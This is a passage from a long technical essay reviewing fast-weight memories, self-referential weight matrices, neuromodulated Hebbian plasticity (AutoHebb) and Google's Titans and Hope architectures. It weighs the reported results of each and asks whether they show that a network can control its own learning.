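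The delta rule corrects only the association it is writing. For example, ignoring $\phi$, storing 2 under the key (1, 0) in a memory with two weights makes the weights (2, 0). Suppose 5 is then stored under the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the first. The network reads 1.2, so the error is 3.8 and the weights become (4.28, 3.04). The second key now returns 5, but the first returns 4.28 instead of 2. This is a small example of catastrophic forgetting. Keys at right angles would avoid it, but a memory with two weights has room for only two such keys. In larger memories, this limit grows in proportion to the length of the keys, so Schlag and colleagues wanted a rule that could at least overwrite associations that were no longer needed.

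### Attention as a memory of this kind

Such networks are closer to transformers than the objection suggests. Linear attention leaves out the softmax of ordinary attention and multiplies each value by $\phi(k_\tau)\cdot\phi(q_t)$ instead of by a share. The layer can then do the sums in a different order:

$$y_t=\sum_{\tau\le t} v_\tau\,\big(\phi(k_\tau)\cdot\phi(q_t)\big)=\Big(\sum_{\tau\le t} v_\tau\otimes\phi(k_\tau)\Big)\,\phi(q_t)$$

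The expression in the large brackets is the Hebbian memory $W_t$. *Images as Weight Matrices* (2022) likewise notes that replacing the delta rule with pure addition and setting the learning rate to 1 gives the standard linear transformer.

Ordinary attention doesn't reduce to a fixed-size matrix in this way, because softmax ties all the scores together. It has to keep every key and value, so its memory grows with the text, but keeping them separate also prevents some confusion. Given 2 and 5 under identical keys, ordinary attention returns their average, 3.5, and keeps both values. In a real transformer, information about position would usually make the two keys differ, so the model could learn to prefer the later value.

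| Design | What changes during use | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | A growing store of keys and values | All the weights |
| Linear attention | A memory matrix, by addition | The slow weights and the Hebbian rule |
| DeltaNet (linear attention with the delta rule) | A memory matrix, by correction, with a computed step size | The slow weights and the delta rule |
| Self-referential matrix | The matrix that computes the keys, queries and step sizes | The delta rule and the other layers |

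The differences are therefore matters of degree. Even in an ordinary transformer, trained matrices determine what goes into the memory and which later queries will retrieve it. The claim that nothing in the network controls what it picks up is too strong, unless in-context learning doesn't count as learning. The objection that nothing lasts is harder to answer, and it also applies to fast weights, because the memory is normally reset for each new text.

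### Hinton's case for fast weights

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped found the field, still thinks something is missing. Sana (2026), an AI company, records that he appeared with its founder, Joel Hellermark, at a summit in New York on May 21. Workday, a business software company, quotes him from a fireside chat with Hellermark: "What they're missing at present is fast weights." Hinton added that the brain competes with transformers by changing its weights quickly to store a lot of recent history efficiently.

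He had given his reasons in an earlier conversation with Hellermark, transcribed in Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*. If someone unexpectedly says "cucumber", a listener will be better at picking out that word from loud noise five minutes later. Hinton doesn't think a group of neurons can have been repeating "cucumber" all that time, since there aren't enough neurons to do this for every word. So the knowledge must be in temporary changes to the connections. Present networks have only two timescales, activations that change with every input and weights that change slowly in training, while the brain has many. (A recent network called Hope also updates its parts at several speeds.)

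Hinton attributes the gap to efficiency. Graphics processors are fast because they process many texts at once with the same weights, which would not work if each text changed the weights in its own way. Linear attention partly avoids this problem, because all the texts share the slow weights and only the memory matrix differs between them. That matrix acts as a set of fast weights, at least in Schmidhuber's sense, so some relatives of the transformer do have them.

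His remark gives limited support to the wider objection, because it concerns how to store recent history efficiently, and a network could have fast weights without much control over its learning. He also does not oppose scaling. In the earlier conversation he said that his former student Ilya Sutskever, who always wanted to make networks bigger, had turned out to be basically right, although new ideas such as the transformer had helped a lot.

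### A matrix that rewrites itself

In a DeltaNet, the slow weights determine how the fast weights change, but nothing changes the slow weights after training. In 1992 and 1993, Schmidhuber proposed removing this division with a recurrent network that could read and modify any of its own weights. According to Irie and colleagues, the network had special units that selected one weight at a time by its binary address. In a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, each address would take 20 binary digits, and changing the whole matrix would take a million operations.

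The version that Irie and colleagues built in 2022 uses keys and the delta rule instead, so it can change the whole matrix at once. A single matrix $W$ does everything:

$$y_t,\,k_t,\,q_t,\,\beta_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(x_t)$$

$$\bar v_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(k_t), \qquad v_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(q_t)$$

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,(v_t-\bar v_t)\otimes\phi(k_t)$$

From the input $x_t$, the matrix computes the layer's output $y_t$, a key, a query and a step size. The key then retrieves the value that the matrix currently stores for that key, and the query retrieves, from the same matrix, the value it should store instead. The last line is the delta rule again, but it now changes the same matrix that produced the key, the query and the step size.

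So the network can change how fast it learns. Suppose the row of the matrix that computes $\beta$ outputs 0 for some input, which means a step size of 0.5, and the query retrieves a target of 2 for that row. In the simplest case, where the key picks out the same part of the matrix as the input does, the row's output moves halfway to the target, from 0 to 1. When that input next appears, the step size will be 0.73.

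Gradient descent trains only the starting values $W_0$. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), which applies this design to continual learning, describes these values as encoding a "seed self-modification algorithm".

The experiments used small networks. On standard tests of learning to classify images from a few examples, the self-referential network and the DeltaNet did about equally well. With one example of each of five handwritten characters, the self-referential network scored 97.4% and the DeltaNet scored 97.2%. With five examples of each of five kinds of photograph, they scored 61.4% and 62.7%, respectively.

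Self-reference helped more when the task changed. The networks first classified handwritten characters and were shown each correct answer one step after their guess, and then the images switched to photographs. On the photographs, the self-referential network scored 53.3% and the DeltaNet 50.4%. Irie and colleagues also trained networks on six video games at once and tested them on new levels. The self-referential network had a normalised score of 20.0, against 18.6 for the DeltaNet and 15.3 for the same network without self-modification. Its lead over the DeltaNet is smaller than the spread between test runs, but its lead over the network that couldn't modify itself is more convincing.

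This is modest evidence that a network can learn to modify itself usefully, and weaker evidence that control over learning was what helped. In the games, the computed step sizes stayed between 0.50 and 0.65, out of a possible range of 0 to 1, and Irie and colleagues found them hard to interpret further. The network may have exercised its control through the keys and queries, which also shape each change. All the weight changes were lost at the end of each game. The self-modifying network had about a million weights, and the main tasks were ones that a network without memory can solve, so the results provide little evidence about language models.

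Self-reference also makes Hinton's efficiency problem worse. Each key depends on the matrix left by the previous step, so the network has to process a text in order, as recurrent networks did. In the game experiments, the self-referential network handled 1,700 steps per second, compared with 2,300 for the DeltaNet and 3,500 for the networks without fast weights. Irie and colleagues also warn of a safety problem, because nothing guarantees that the changes a network makes to itself will preserve the objective it was trained for.

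### Who learns the learning rule?

The self-referential matrix was meant to solve an old problem of infinite regress. If people shouldn't fix a network's learning rule, an outer loop can learn it. But the outer loop has its own learning rule, which is open to the same objection. A third loop could learn that rule, and so on.

Researchers ran into this regress when they followed the DeltaNet with the DeltaDelta Net, in which another fast-weight programmer changes the slow weights. Irie and colleagues point out that such a hierarchy has no natural stopping point, because the highest programmer always has fixed weights. They replace the levels with a single matrix that changes its own weights, including the weights that control those changes.

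This removes the fixed programmer, but not every fixed rule. The matrix can change its keys, targets and step sizes, but it can't replace the delta rule. People also chose $\sigma$ and $\phi$, and ordinary gradient descent trained $W_0$. Something always has to stay fixed. Presumably the same is true of brains, since no amount of learning changes the chemistry of a synapse. If so, it's unreasonable to require a network to control every part of its learning. Anyone who raises the objection has to say which parts a network must control, and why fixing the others does no harm.

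In *Greedy dynamical meta-learning*, Yom (2026) openly accepts a fixed bottom level. Yom thinks self-referential networks are a good idea that has never worked as intended, and blames gradient descent. The effect of a small change can grow or shrink exponentially with the number of steps. If it grows by 10% per step, it is around 14,000 times larger after 100 steps, and a gradient over thousands of steps becomes useless. Irie and colleagues calculated their gradients over only 50 steps of a game at a time. One alternative is to try random changes and keep the good ones, but Yom estimates that the number of measurements needed to find the right direction grows with the square of the number of weights, so a network with a billion weights would need about a billion billion measurements.

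Yom proposes letting the agent shape its own mutations. The weights and activations together form one system that changes over time, partly at random, under fixed laws of motion. An inner loop starts several copies, lets them run, and continues from the most promising one. An outer loop adjusts only how long a generation lasts and how far ahead to test. Selection should favour agents whose changes tend to preserve and improve what they know, even though no agent can rewrite the laws. Yom expects performance to depend on how well people design those laws, and leaves the design to a later paper.

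Yom's experiments simulate very small systems without neural networks. One system repeatedly stretches and folds a line, and has two adjustable parameters. The long-run reward has a known formula, so Yom could check two ways of estimating how the reward changes with the parameters. Estimates from sampling slowly approached the right answer, while those from gradients through the whole sequence quickly grew towards infinity.

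A second simulation followed ten random paths of a system with a hidden "intelligence" and a visible performance that lags behind it. The best path reached its highest intelligence at about time 0.25, but the paths were easiest to tell apart by performance at about time 1. By then, the best path's intelligence had already fallen. Yom's inner loop therefore picks the best path by its later performance but continues from that path's earlier state.

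This neat point about timing could matter for any system that learns over long periods, but it doesn't support Yom's conclusion that random mutation and selection over long periods are the only way to learn how to learn. Yom chose the taffy system because it is chaotic, and large networks may not behave like it. Attention also gives gradients a short path between distant tokens, without passing through every step in between. The self-referential matrix learned by gradient descent to modify itself, if only modestly. GPT-3 also learned by gradient descent to pick up new tasks from its context, without being given control over its weights.

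## Networks that decide when to change their own connections

On its own, the Hebbian rule stores every coincidence of activity at the two ends of a connection, important or not. Brains seem to be more selective. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018) describes a theory in which joint activity only sets a temporary flag at the synapse, the contact between two neurons. The synapse changes strength only if a third factor arrives before the flag fades. This factor can signal reward, punishment, surprise or novelty, and chemicals such as dopamine may carry it. Researchers call this a three-factor rule because the change depends on the activity at both ends and on this signal.

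The flag fades quickly. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* cites an experiment on neurons from the striatum, a brain region involved in choosing actions, in which dopamine enlarged synapses only if it came roughly 0.3 to 2 seconds after the input. *Formation of an auditory sensory representation in posterior striatum* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in part of the striatum reduced gerbils' learning of a task with sounds, and stimulating the receptors increased it. Such interventions matter because recordings alone cannot prove a cause, a point *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* makes about the finding that dopamine neurons respond to the difference between predicted and actual reward.

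*Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* models the change in a synapse as a product of the input activity, the output activity and a function of the dopamine level. Artificial networks use nearly the same product, but they replace the dopamine level with a number that the network computes.

### Earlier artificial versions

*Online Task Adaptation via Self-Organisation* (Proroković, 2026) describes the first steps toward such networks. Differentiable plasticity (2018) used gradient descent to train both a network's ordinary weights and the plasticity of selected connections, which then changed by a Hebbian rule during use. Backpropamine (2019) added neuromodulatory signals, so the network also learned when and how to change those connections. ANML (2020) uses one network to modulate another that makes predictions, but its weights change by gradient steps instead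 of a Hebbian rule.

In *AutoHebb*, Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026) built on the Backpropamine line of work. They removed the recurrent connections and moved the signal into its own small network, partly to make it easier to work out what the trained network does.

### One signal for thousands of connections

AutoHebb has a main network, which answers questions, and a control network, which sets how the main network learns. Each layer of the main network computes

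$$h_i=\tanh\big((W_i+A_i\odot P_i(t))\,h_{i-1}+b_i\big)$$

where $h_{i-1}$ is the activity coming in and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Every connection has a fixed weight in $W_i$ and a plastic weight in $P_i$. The numbers in $A_i$, also fixed during use, determine how much each plastic weight counts.

On each trial, the main network receives two items and answers 0 or 1. It then gets feedback, 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The control network combines this feedback with the activity of the main network's last hidden layer and computes a single number $m$ between −1 and 1. The plastic weights then change by a three-factor rule:

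$$P_i(t+1)=\lambda P_i(t)+\eta\,m\,h_i\,h_{i-1}^{T}$$

Suppose nothing decays ($\lambda=1$), the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1, and the neurons at the two ends of a connection have activities of 0.8 and 0.5. If $m=1$, the plastic weight rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04. If $m=0$, it stays the same, and if $m=-1$, it falls by 0.04. In a layer with 200 inputs and 200 outputs, all 40,000 connections share the same $m$, but they change by different amounts because the activities at their ends differ. A negative entry in $A_i$ reverses the effect of a change on its connection.

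Unlike a DeltaNet, AutoHebb can reverse a change, but it needs feedback on whether its answer was right. It has less control than a self-referential matrix in one respect, because the weights that compute $m$ stay fixed during use.

The plastic weights start each episode at zero. Gradient descent trains everything else, including $\eta$ and the control network, in an outer loop of up to 100,000 episodes.

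### Learning a ranking from neighbours

The first test was transitive inference, a classic task in animal psychology. A learner who knows that A ranks above B and B above C should infer that A ranks above C. In each episode, Levine and colleagues created eight items, each a random list of 100 entries of +1 or −1, and gave them a hidden order from A to H. The network saw 20 trials with neighbouring pairs, about three per pair. The experimenters then froze its plastic weights and tested it on pairs such as B and E. They did not score pairs containing A or H because A always wins and H always loses, so a learner could get those right without inference.

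A version with two control networks, each with its own signal and its own plastic weights, was right 98.6% of the time. The best rival, a Hebbian network that received the feedback as an extra input instead of using it to compute $m$, scored 87.8%. AutoHebb with one signal scored 90.4%, but its lead over this rival is smaller than the margin of error. Only the version with two signals was clearly better, and its second set of plastic weights may explain part of its lead, because none of the Hebbian rivals had a second set.

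Levine and colleagues then trained simpler and simpler networks with one signal until they found the smallest that could still do the task. It represents each item's rank as a single number and picks the item with the higher number. After a right answer, $m$ is close to zero, so the connections barely change. After a wrong answer, $m$ is negative, which weakens the associations that produced the answer. Suppose B has a rank of 0.1 and C has 0.3, so the network wrongly picks C. With a learning rate of 0.7, both ranks move by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so B rises to 0.24 and C falls to 0.16. (The real network keeps separate ranks for the left and right positions.) Once all the neighbours are in order, the whole list is too, so the network doesn't need to be trained on B and E together.

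This explanation makes the control network look less impressive, because a person could have written "change only after mistakes" in one line. Proroković used a similar rule in a network where a fixed formula makes each memory change proportional to the size of the prediction error. With the slow weights fixed, one pass through 2,500 labelled photographs raised accuracy on new five-class tasks from 20.0% to 48.2%. A similar network trained from scratch on each task by gradient descent reached 54.4%.

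A harder test was to join two rankings. The network learned A to D and E to H as separate lists, and was then shown only the pair D and E, four times. It had to infer, for example, that B ranks above F. Changing only the ranks of D and E isn't enough. The simplest network that succeeded has two layers of plastic weights. The first layer retrieves items that appeared earlier alongside the current ones, so the ranks of the retrieved items change too. Levine and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, a single mistake on D and E is enough to put all the items in the right order. AutoHebb with two signals scored 97.6% on this test and the best rival scored 83.8%, although the outer loop had trained neither to join lists.

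### Two kinds of task without a label

The other basic task was grouping, with nine items divided into three groups of three. The network learned from feedback which pairs belonged to the same group, then had to judge pairs it had not seen. The answers followed from the pairs it had learned: if A belongs with B and B with C, then A belongs with C.

In the most demanding comparison, the network learned a ranking and then a grouping, and was tested on both only at the end. It received no signal indicating which task it was doing. The table gives accuracy on the inferred pairs, where guessing would score 50%. The last entry, A-GEM, is an ordinary gradient method that keeps examples from the first task to avoid forgetting it.

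| Network | Ranking alone | Grouping alone | Ranking, after both tasks | Grouping, after both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoHebb, two signals | 98.6 | 93.3 | 87.7 | 77.2 |
| AutoHebb, one signal | 90.4 | 94.5 | 70.0 | 56.7 |
| Best Hebbian network without a signal | 87.8 | 84.4 | 71.6 | 51.9 |
| ANML | 70.2 | 83.1 | 63.0 | 70.0 |
| A-GEM | not tested | not tested | 87.4 | 50.5 |

Of the twelve rivals, only ANML was clearly above chance on both tasks. AutoHebb with two signals did about equally well when the grouping came first. This is the study's best evidence that modulating plasticity helps with continual learning, but it is weaker than the averages suggest. The 77.2% combines 93.0% on pairs from different groups with only 61.4% on pairs from the same group, and all the networks tended to answer "different". With one signal, AutoHebb was no better than the Hebbian network without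 any signal, and its results varied widely over only three training runs. The tasks were also partly labelled, because only grouping trials ever paired an item with itself.

Levine and colleagues removed those trials from a longer test with ten tasks in random order. AutoHebb stayed ahead of ANML and OML, another gradient-based method, but its accuracy fell faster. In this test, the outer loop adjusted the decay rate $\lambda$, starting from about 0.98. At that value, about a third of a change remains after 54 trials, the length of one grouping task.

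### Turning plasticity down

Repetition is a problem for many learning rules. If $m$ stayed at 1 in the example above and the activities did not change, 100 repeats of one trial would add 4 to the plastic weight. That could easily outweigh what the network had learned from other trials. If $m$ instead fell steadily to zero over the first 20 repeats, the total added would be only about 0.4.

Levine and colleagues tested this by showing trained networks the pair D and E another 100 times after the usual 20 ranking trials. AutoHebb's signal faded to zero after about 20 repeats, and its accuracy on the other pairs hardly changed. ANML and OML fell to chance on several pairs that included D or E. Animals also keep the rest of a ranking after this kind of repetition, which the outer loop had not trained AutoHebb to handle.

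A network therefore stopped its own learning when there was nothing left to learn, which is a small example of the control that critics of fixed weights ask for. But the smallest ranking network changes its connections only after mistakes, so it automatically stops learning once it makes none. The repetition test also left out the Hebbian networks without a signal, so it's unclear whether they would have failed it.

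### The missing transformer

All these tasks are very small. The items are random vectors with no meaning, there are only two possible answers, and feedback follows every trial while the network is learning. Few jobs are like this. A doctor may never find out whether a diagnosis was right, and a single number showing that a written answer is wrong gives little information about what to write instead.

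The paper's tests are "zero-shot" only in the sense that the particular items were new. In earlier episodes with other items, the outer loop had also trained the networks on non-neighbouring pairs and given those pairs three times the weight. The comparison may also favour AutoHebb. Levine and colleagues tuned the rivals on ranking and kept those settings for every task, but they gave AutoHebb a different outer learning rate for grouping. Some of the rivals that failed at grouping might have done better with settings tuned for that task.

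Neither the main results nor the appendices include a transformer, which is the biggest gap for the question of whether AGI needs a new architecture. The two-task episodes had at most 220 training trials, so a transformer could have kept every trial in its context and attended to the first task's trials while answering questions about the second. It would not have had to protect old weights from new changes.

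Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, tested ranking in two-layer transformers by giving them, in context, the correct order of neighbouring pairs from a list of seven items. Transformers trained only on neighbouring pairs learned to find the matching example and copy its answer, so they failed on other pairs, except those with an item from the end of the list. Transformers also trained on non-neighbouring pairs, as AutoHebb was, learned to infer the order. Transformers trained only to fit linear functions to examples could infer it too. So a network with fixed weights can handle at least the simplest of AutoHebb's tasks, though Geerts and colleagues didn't test grouping or a sequence of tasks.

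One of their results favours learning in the weights. A transformer that learned a single ranking in its weights through ordinary training could infer the order of items far apart in the ranking after seeing only neighbouring pairs. The same facts may therefore generalize differently depending on where a model stores them. But the training took 14,000 steps, far more than AutoHebb's 20 trials.

### Plasticity inside a transformer

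Levine and colleagues suggest adding AutoHebb's plastic weights to transformers in future work. Chaudhary (2025), in *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers*, had already tried something similar, with fast weights in the feed-forward layers of a two-layer transformer. Chaudhary's Hebbian version uses the rule

$$w(t+1)=(1-\eta(t))\,w(t)+\eta(t)\,\alpha\circ\big(p(t)\,q(t)^{T}\big)$$

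where $p$ and $q$ are the activities going into and out of the layer, $\alpha$ holds a trained learning rate for each connection, and $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. The model computes $\eta(t)$, which lies between 0 and 0.2, at every token. A high value writes more of the new association and also erases more of the old ones. A second version replaces the Hebbian product with the gradient of a loss that the model calculates from its own outputs, so it needs no correct answers during use.

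| Task | No plasticity | Hebbian | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling five symbols after a delay (% correct) | 72.1 | 72.7 | 74.5 |
| Remembering which reward goes with which cue (error) | 0.053 | 0.065 | 0.064 |
| Inferring a function from ten examples (error) | 1.997 | 1.546 | 1.589 |
| Classifying photographs, one example per class (% correct) | 28.9 | 31.9 | 27.4 |
| Classifying handwritten characters, one example per class (% correct) | 19.2 | 23.7 | 20.1 |

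Plasticity helped most with inferring a function, where the Hebbian version cut the error by 23%. It brought small gains in recall and none in remembering rewards. The image tasks had five classes, so guessing would score 20%, and the plain transformer had learned almost nothing about handwritten characters, probably because training was very short, at most 500 episodes. In *Where to Bind Matters* (Money, Penchala and colleagues, 2026), a plain vision transformer trained for up to 36,000 episodes scored 94.1% on a similar test. Chaudhary's results therefore show that plasticity can help a barely trained transformer, but provide little evidence about whether it helps a well-trained one.

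Chaudhary also set the maximum of $\eta(t)$ to zero, and accuracy on photographs fell from 31.9% to 29.6%, close to the plain model's. Chaudhary concludes that the Hebbian version depends critically on choosing when to learn, but a maximum of zero switches off the fast weights altogether, so the result can't separate the value of good timing from the value of having fast weights at all. Holding $\eta(t)$ at a constant value above zero would be a better test.

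Earlier work that Chaudhary cites found a much larger benefit in recurrent networks, where Hebbian plasticity raised accuracy on the same photograph task from 39.9% to 55.5%. Recurrent networks may gain more from extra memory because a transformer can already look back at every example. With eight layers, the gradient version became unstable after about 3,000 steps, while the Hebbian version stayed stable but recalled no more symbols than before.

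Money and colleagues added Hebbian modules to larger vision transformers, with up to 29 million weights. The modules' learning rate stays fixed after training, so the experiments test fast weights without a neuromodulatory signal. In Swin, a design that processes an image in stages of decreasing resolution, adding one module after the last stage raised accuracy by 0.3 points with one example per class and 0.5 points with five. With three or ten examples, accuracy fell slightly. In two other designs, adding a module to every block lowered accuracy by 3.7 and 6.9 points with one example per class. Money and colleagues attribute these drops to where the modules were placed, but they didn't test a single final module in those two designs or a module at every stage of Swin, and they used only one random seed.

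## Networks that learn at several speeds: Nested Learning and Hope

AutoHebb's plastic weights all decay at one rate, which stays the same during use. According to Hinton, brains change at many speeds. Researchers at Google have built several networks around a similar idea. The best known is Hope, which updates some of its weights often and others rarely while it reads a text. Hope is based on an earlier design called Titans.

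### A memory that trains while the model reads

To hold more than linear attention's single matrix can, without the growing store of ordinary attention, Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, propose a memory that is itself a small neural network. To store an association, the model trains this network for one step, so that the key $k_t$ produces something closer to the value $v_t$. The loss $\ell$ is the squared error, and the memory's weights $M$ change as follows:

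$$S_t=\eta_t S_{t-1}-\theta_t\,\nabla\ell(M_{t-1};x_t)$$

$$M_t=(1-\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1}+S_t$$

The gradient is large when the memory's output is far from the value, so Behrouz and colleagues call it "surprise". The step size $\theta_t$ sets how strongly a new surprise changes the memory, and $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the old memory to erase. $\eta_t$ sets how much of the previous change carries over to the next token, an effect called momentum. The model computes all three rates from the current token. With a single layer and no momentum or erasing, this is the delta rule again.

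Suppose the memory is a single number $M$ that starts at zero, and a token arrives with key 1 and value 2. The gradient of $(M-2)^2$ at $M=0$ is −4, so a step size of 0.25 raises the memory to 1. If the next few tokens have a key of zero, they produce no gradient, but with $\eta=0.5$ and no erasing, the memory still rises by 0.5, then by 0.25, and so on towards 2.

Behrouz and colleagues added momentum because important details often follow a surprising event without being surprising themselves. But momentum carries forward the update the event caused, so it mainly finishes storing the event. It helps with the later details only if their keys resemble the event's.

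A complete Titans model combines this memory with attention over a limited window of recent tokens and with trained vectors that stay fixed during use. The memory can supply extra context for the attention layer, work alongside it, or form a separate layer. Titans handled more than two million tokens in tests of finding a hidden item in a long text. It outperformed transformers with the same attention window and roughly matched those that attended to the whole text.

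Google had not published the code for Titans, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt the model from its description. They tested it on filling in missing words, forecasting time series and making recommendations. The memory consistently improved on attention alone, but the full model did not always beat established models. Di Nepi and colleagues attribute this to the way Titans splits its input into chunks.

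### Learning problems inside learning problems

Some of the weights in Titans change during use, while the rest change only in training. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this by treating a model and its optimizer as a set of learning problems, each with its own data and loss, ordered by how often each is updated.

In a linear-attention model trained with momentum, different parts learn at different speeds. The memory matrix learns from tokens and changes with each one, while the matrices that compute keys, values and queries learn from whole texts and change once per training step. If each training step uses a text of 1,000 tokens, the memory matrix's update frequency is 1,000 times as high. The optimizer's momentum is also a kind of memory, but it stores gradients instead of tokens.

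Seeing the optimizer this way suggests another cause of catastrophic forgetting. With the usual decay rate of 0.9, the last 44 or so gradients make up 99% of the momentum. If training moves from law to chemistry, the optimizer soon has no record of which directions mattered for law, so it can push the weights in directions that damage the earlier skill.

Behrouz and colleagues therefore designed an optimizer with a second, slower momentum. It reached a lower loss than two standard optimizers when training image classifiers with 24 million and 86 million weights. But it was slower than one of those optimizers, and Behrouz and colleagues warn that it may be hard to use on larger networks.

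In this scheme, a transformer in use has only two speeds. Attention adapts to every token, so its update frequency counts as infinite, while the feed-forward layers never change, so theirs is zero. Behrouz and colleagues compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person remembers the distant past and can follow the present but cannot form new lasting memories.

"Nested Learning" also describes pre-training as in-context learning with the entire training set as the context. It classifies test-time training as another form of in-context learning, because what the model learns is lost when the context ends. By that standard, the memory in Titans does not give a model lasting knowledge either.

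Much of this is redescription, which is useful for comparing designs and reveals an obvious gap between update frequencies of zero and infinity. Experiments with Hope are needed to show whether filling that gap makes a model better.

### Feed-forward blocks on a schedule

Hope fills the gap with a continuum memory system, a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different intervals. With three blocks, each token's vector passes through all of them in turn:

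$$y_t=\mathrm{MLP}_3\big(\mathrm{MLP}_2(\mathrm{MLP}_1(x_t))\big)$$

MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, is another name for a feed-forward network. Block $\ell$ keeps its weights $\theta_\ell$ fixed for $C_\ell$ tokens while the gradients add up, and then changes them all at once:

$$\theta_\ell\;\leftarrow\;\theta_\ell-\sum_{\text{last }C_\ell\text{ tokens}}\eta_t\,\nabla L(\theta_\ell;x_t)$$

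For language, $L$ is the usual next-token loss, so the text itself provides the feedback.

If the blocks update every 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, they change 16 times, 4 times and once over a text of 8,192 tokens. Suppose a character's nickname appears in only one 512-token stretch. The fastest block's next update depends entirely on that stretch. For the slowest block, it is one of sixteen stretches summed into a single update, so the block responds mostly to patterns that recur throughout the text.

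Behrouz and colleagues argue that this protects against forgetting, because knowledge that one block loses may survive in another. Training can then pass it back, since gradient descent adjusts the starting weights of all the blocks together. This is a good reason to expect slower forgetting, but it isn't a guarantee. At token 8,192 in the example, all three blocks change at once, and Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge in *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) that catastrophic forgetting can occur when updates coincide like this.

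Most tokens trigger no update, which limits the computation the system needs. Because the weights stay the same within an interval, the hardware can process that interval's tokens in parallel.

An ordinary transformer block is the special case with a single feed-forward block that doesn't update during use. Developers can therefore build this half of Hope from a trained transformer, using its feed-forward layers as the starting weights and assigning each an update interval. If they set the learning rates during use to zero, they get the original model back.

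### A memory that makes its own targets

The other half does replace attention. In the original Titans, fixed matrices compute the keys and values. In the self-modifying version, small two-layer networks compute them, and these networks change during use as well:

$$k_t=M^{k}_{t-1}(x_t),\qquad v_t=M^{v}_{t-1}(x_t),\qquad \eta_t=M^{\eta}_{t-1}(x_t),\qquad \alpha_t=M^{\alpha}_{t-1}(x_t)$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, and $\alpha_t$ is now the share of the old memory to keep. Another network of the same kind stores the content. Each network, labelled $j$, then makes its own target from the value and moves towards it:

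$$\hat v^{\,j}_t=M^{j}_{t-1}(v_t)$$

$$M^{j}_t=M^{j}_{t-1}\big(\alpha_t I-\eta_t k_t k_t^{T}\big)-\eta_t\,\nabla\ell\big(M^{j}_{t-1};\,k_t,\hat v^{\,j}_t\big)$$

The expression in brackets decays the old memory and erases some of what it holds under the current key. The gradient step then moves the network's output for that key towards the new target. Because $M^{\eta}$ is updated by the same rule, the text the model has already read can change how fast it learns from the rest.

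Irie and colleagues' self-referential matrix did something similar, but it was slow because it had to process text one token at a time. Hope avoids most of this delay by using the weights at the start of each chunk of text to compute the keys, values and rates for the whole chunk. The drawback is that the model can adjust how it learns only once per chunk instead of at every token.

Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, say the design has "infinite, looped learning levels". This is somewhat overstated, because people chose the form of the update rule and the chunk lengths, and neither ever changes.

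Hope puts the self-modifying memory first and the continuum memory system after it. Behrouz and colleagues see the two as complementary, since the self-modifying memory has a rich learning rule but little capacity, while the continuum memory system's feed-forward blocks have a simple rule and a lot of capacity. This division is awkward for the debate about learning control, because the self-modifying memory controls its own learning but starts each text from the same trained weights, and the continuum memory system, which is meant to hold lasting knowledge, updates on a schedule that people set.

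### Better prediction, worse recall

Behrouz and colleagues trained Hope and the comparison models from scratch on the same data. The larger models had 1.3 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion tokens. The main measure was perplexity, which expresses a model's average uncertainty as a number of equally likely options, so lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity on WikiText | Average of eight language and common-sense tests (%) |
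|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 17.92 | 53.4 |
| Samba (attention with a recurrent network) | 16.15 | 54.5 |
| Titans | 15.60 | 56.8 |
| Hope | 14.39 | 58.0 |

The drop in perplexity from 17.92 to 14.39 means the loss is 7.6% lower. Under the formula Gwern used for GPT-3, a reduction of that size would take about five times the compute, although the formula describes different models and data. Titans had already achieved about two thirds of the drop in perplexity, before Google's researchers added several learning speeds or self-modification. Hope also had a lower perplexity than the transformer with 760 million weights and 30 billion tokens, at 18.68 against 24.18.

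The transformer still outperformed Hope at recalling exact details from the context. On FDA, a test of extracting stated facts from US Food and Drug Administration documents, the transformer scored 67.3% and Hope 41.9%. The gap was much smaller on some other recall tests. On questions from Google searches, for example, the transformer scored 22.0% and Hope 21.2%.

Another set of tests hides items in long texts. Behrouz and colleagues trained new models for these on about 50 billion tokens.

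| Task, with 16,000 tokens of text | Transformer | Titans | Hope | Hope-Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one passkey | 79.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Find one number | 94.2 | 75.4 | 78.2 | 94.4 |
| Find the right item among several keys | 61.4 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 60.8 |

Hope did best on the easiest task but fell far behind when a text contained several keys, roughly as one would expect from a memory of fixed size. Google's announcement calls Hope's memory management in such tasks superior, but its chart compares Hope only with Titans and two other models that also compress the past, not with the transformer.

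Hope-Attention keeps ordinary attention and adds only the continuum memory system. Across 18 combinations of task and length, it beat the transformer in 11 and lost in six, mostly by a point or two except on the passkey task. The safer reading is that the memory system does not harm retrieval and that attention accounts for most of the retrieval performance, though Behrouz and colleagues present the results as an advantage for the memory system.

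Hope did better on BABILong, a benchmark of questions about facts scattered through very long texts. It still performed well at ten million tokens, whereas large models such as GPT-4 failed at around 128,000 to 256,000. The comparison favours Hope, because it had been trained on the benchmark's tasks and the large models had not. Behrouz and colleagues say that the small models, including Hope, can do much worse without this training.

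### New categories for an old Llama

None of these results shows that a model can keep learning. To test that, Behrouz and colleagues used class-incremental learning, in which a model is given new categories over time and must eventually choose among all of them. One dataset has 150 kinds of request to a digital assistant, another has 77 kinds of question to a bank, and a third has 70 topics from Wikipedia.

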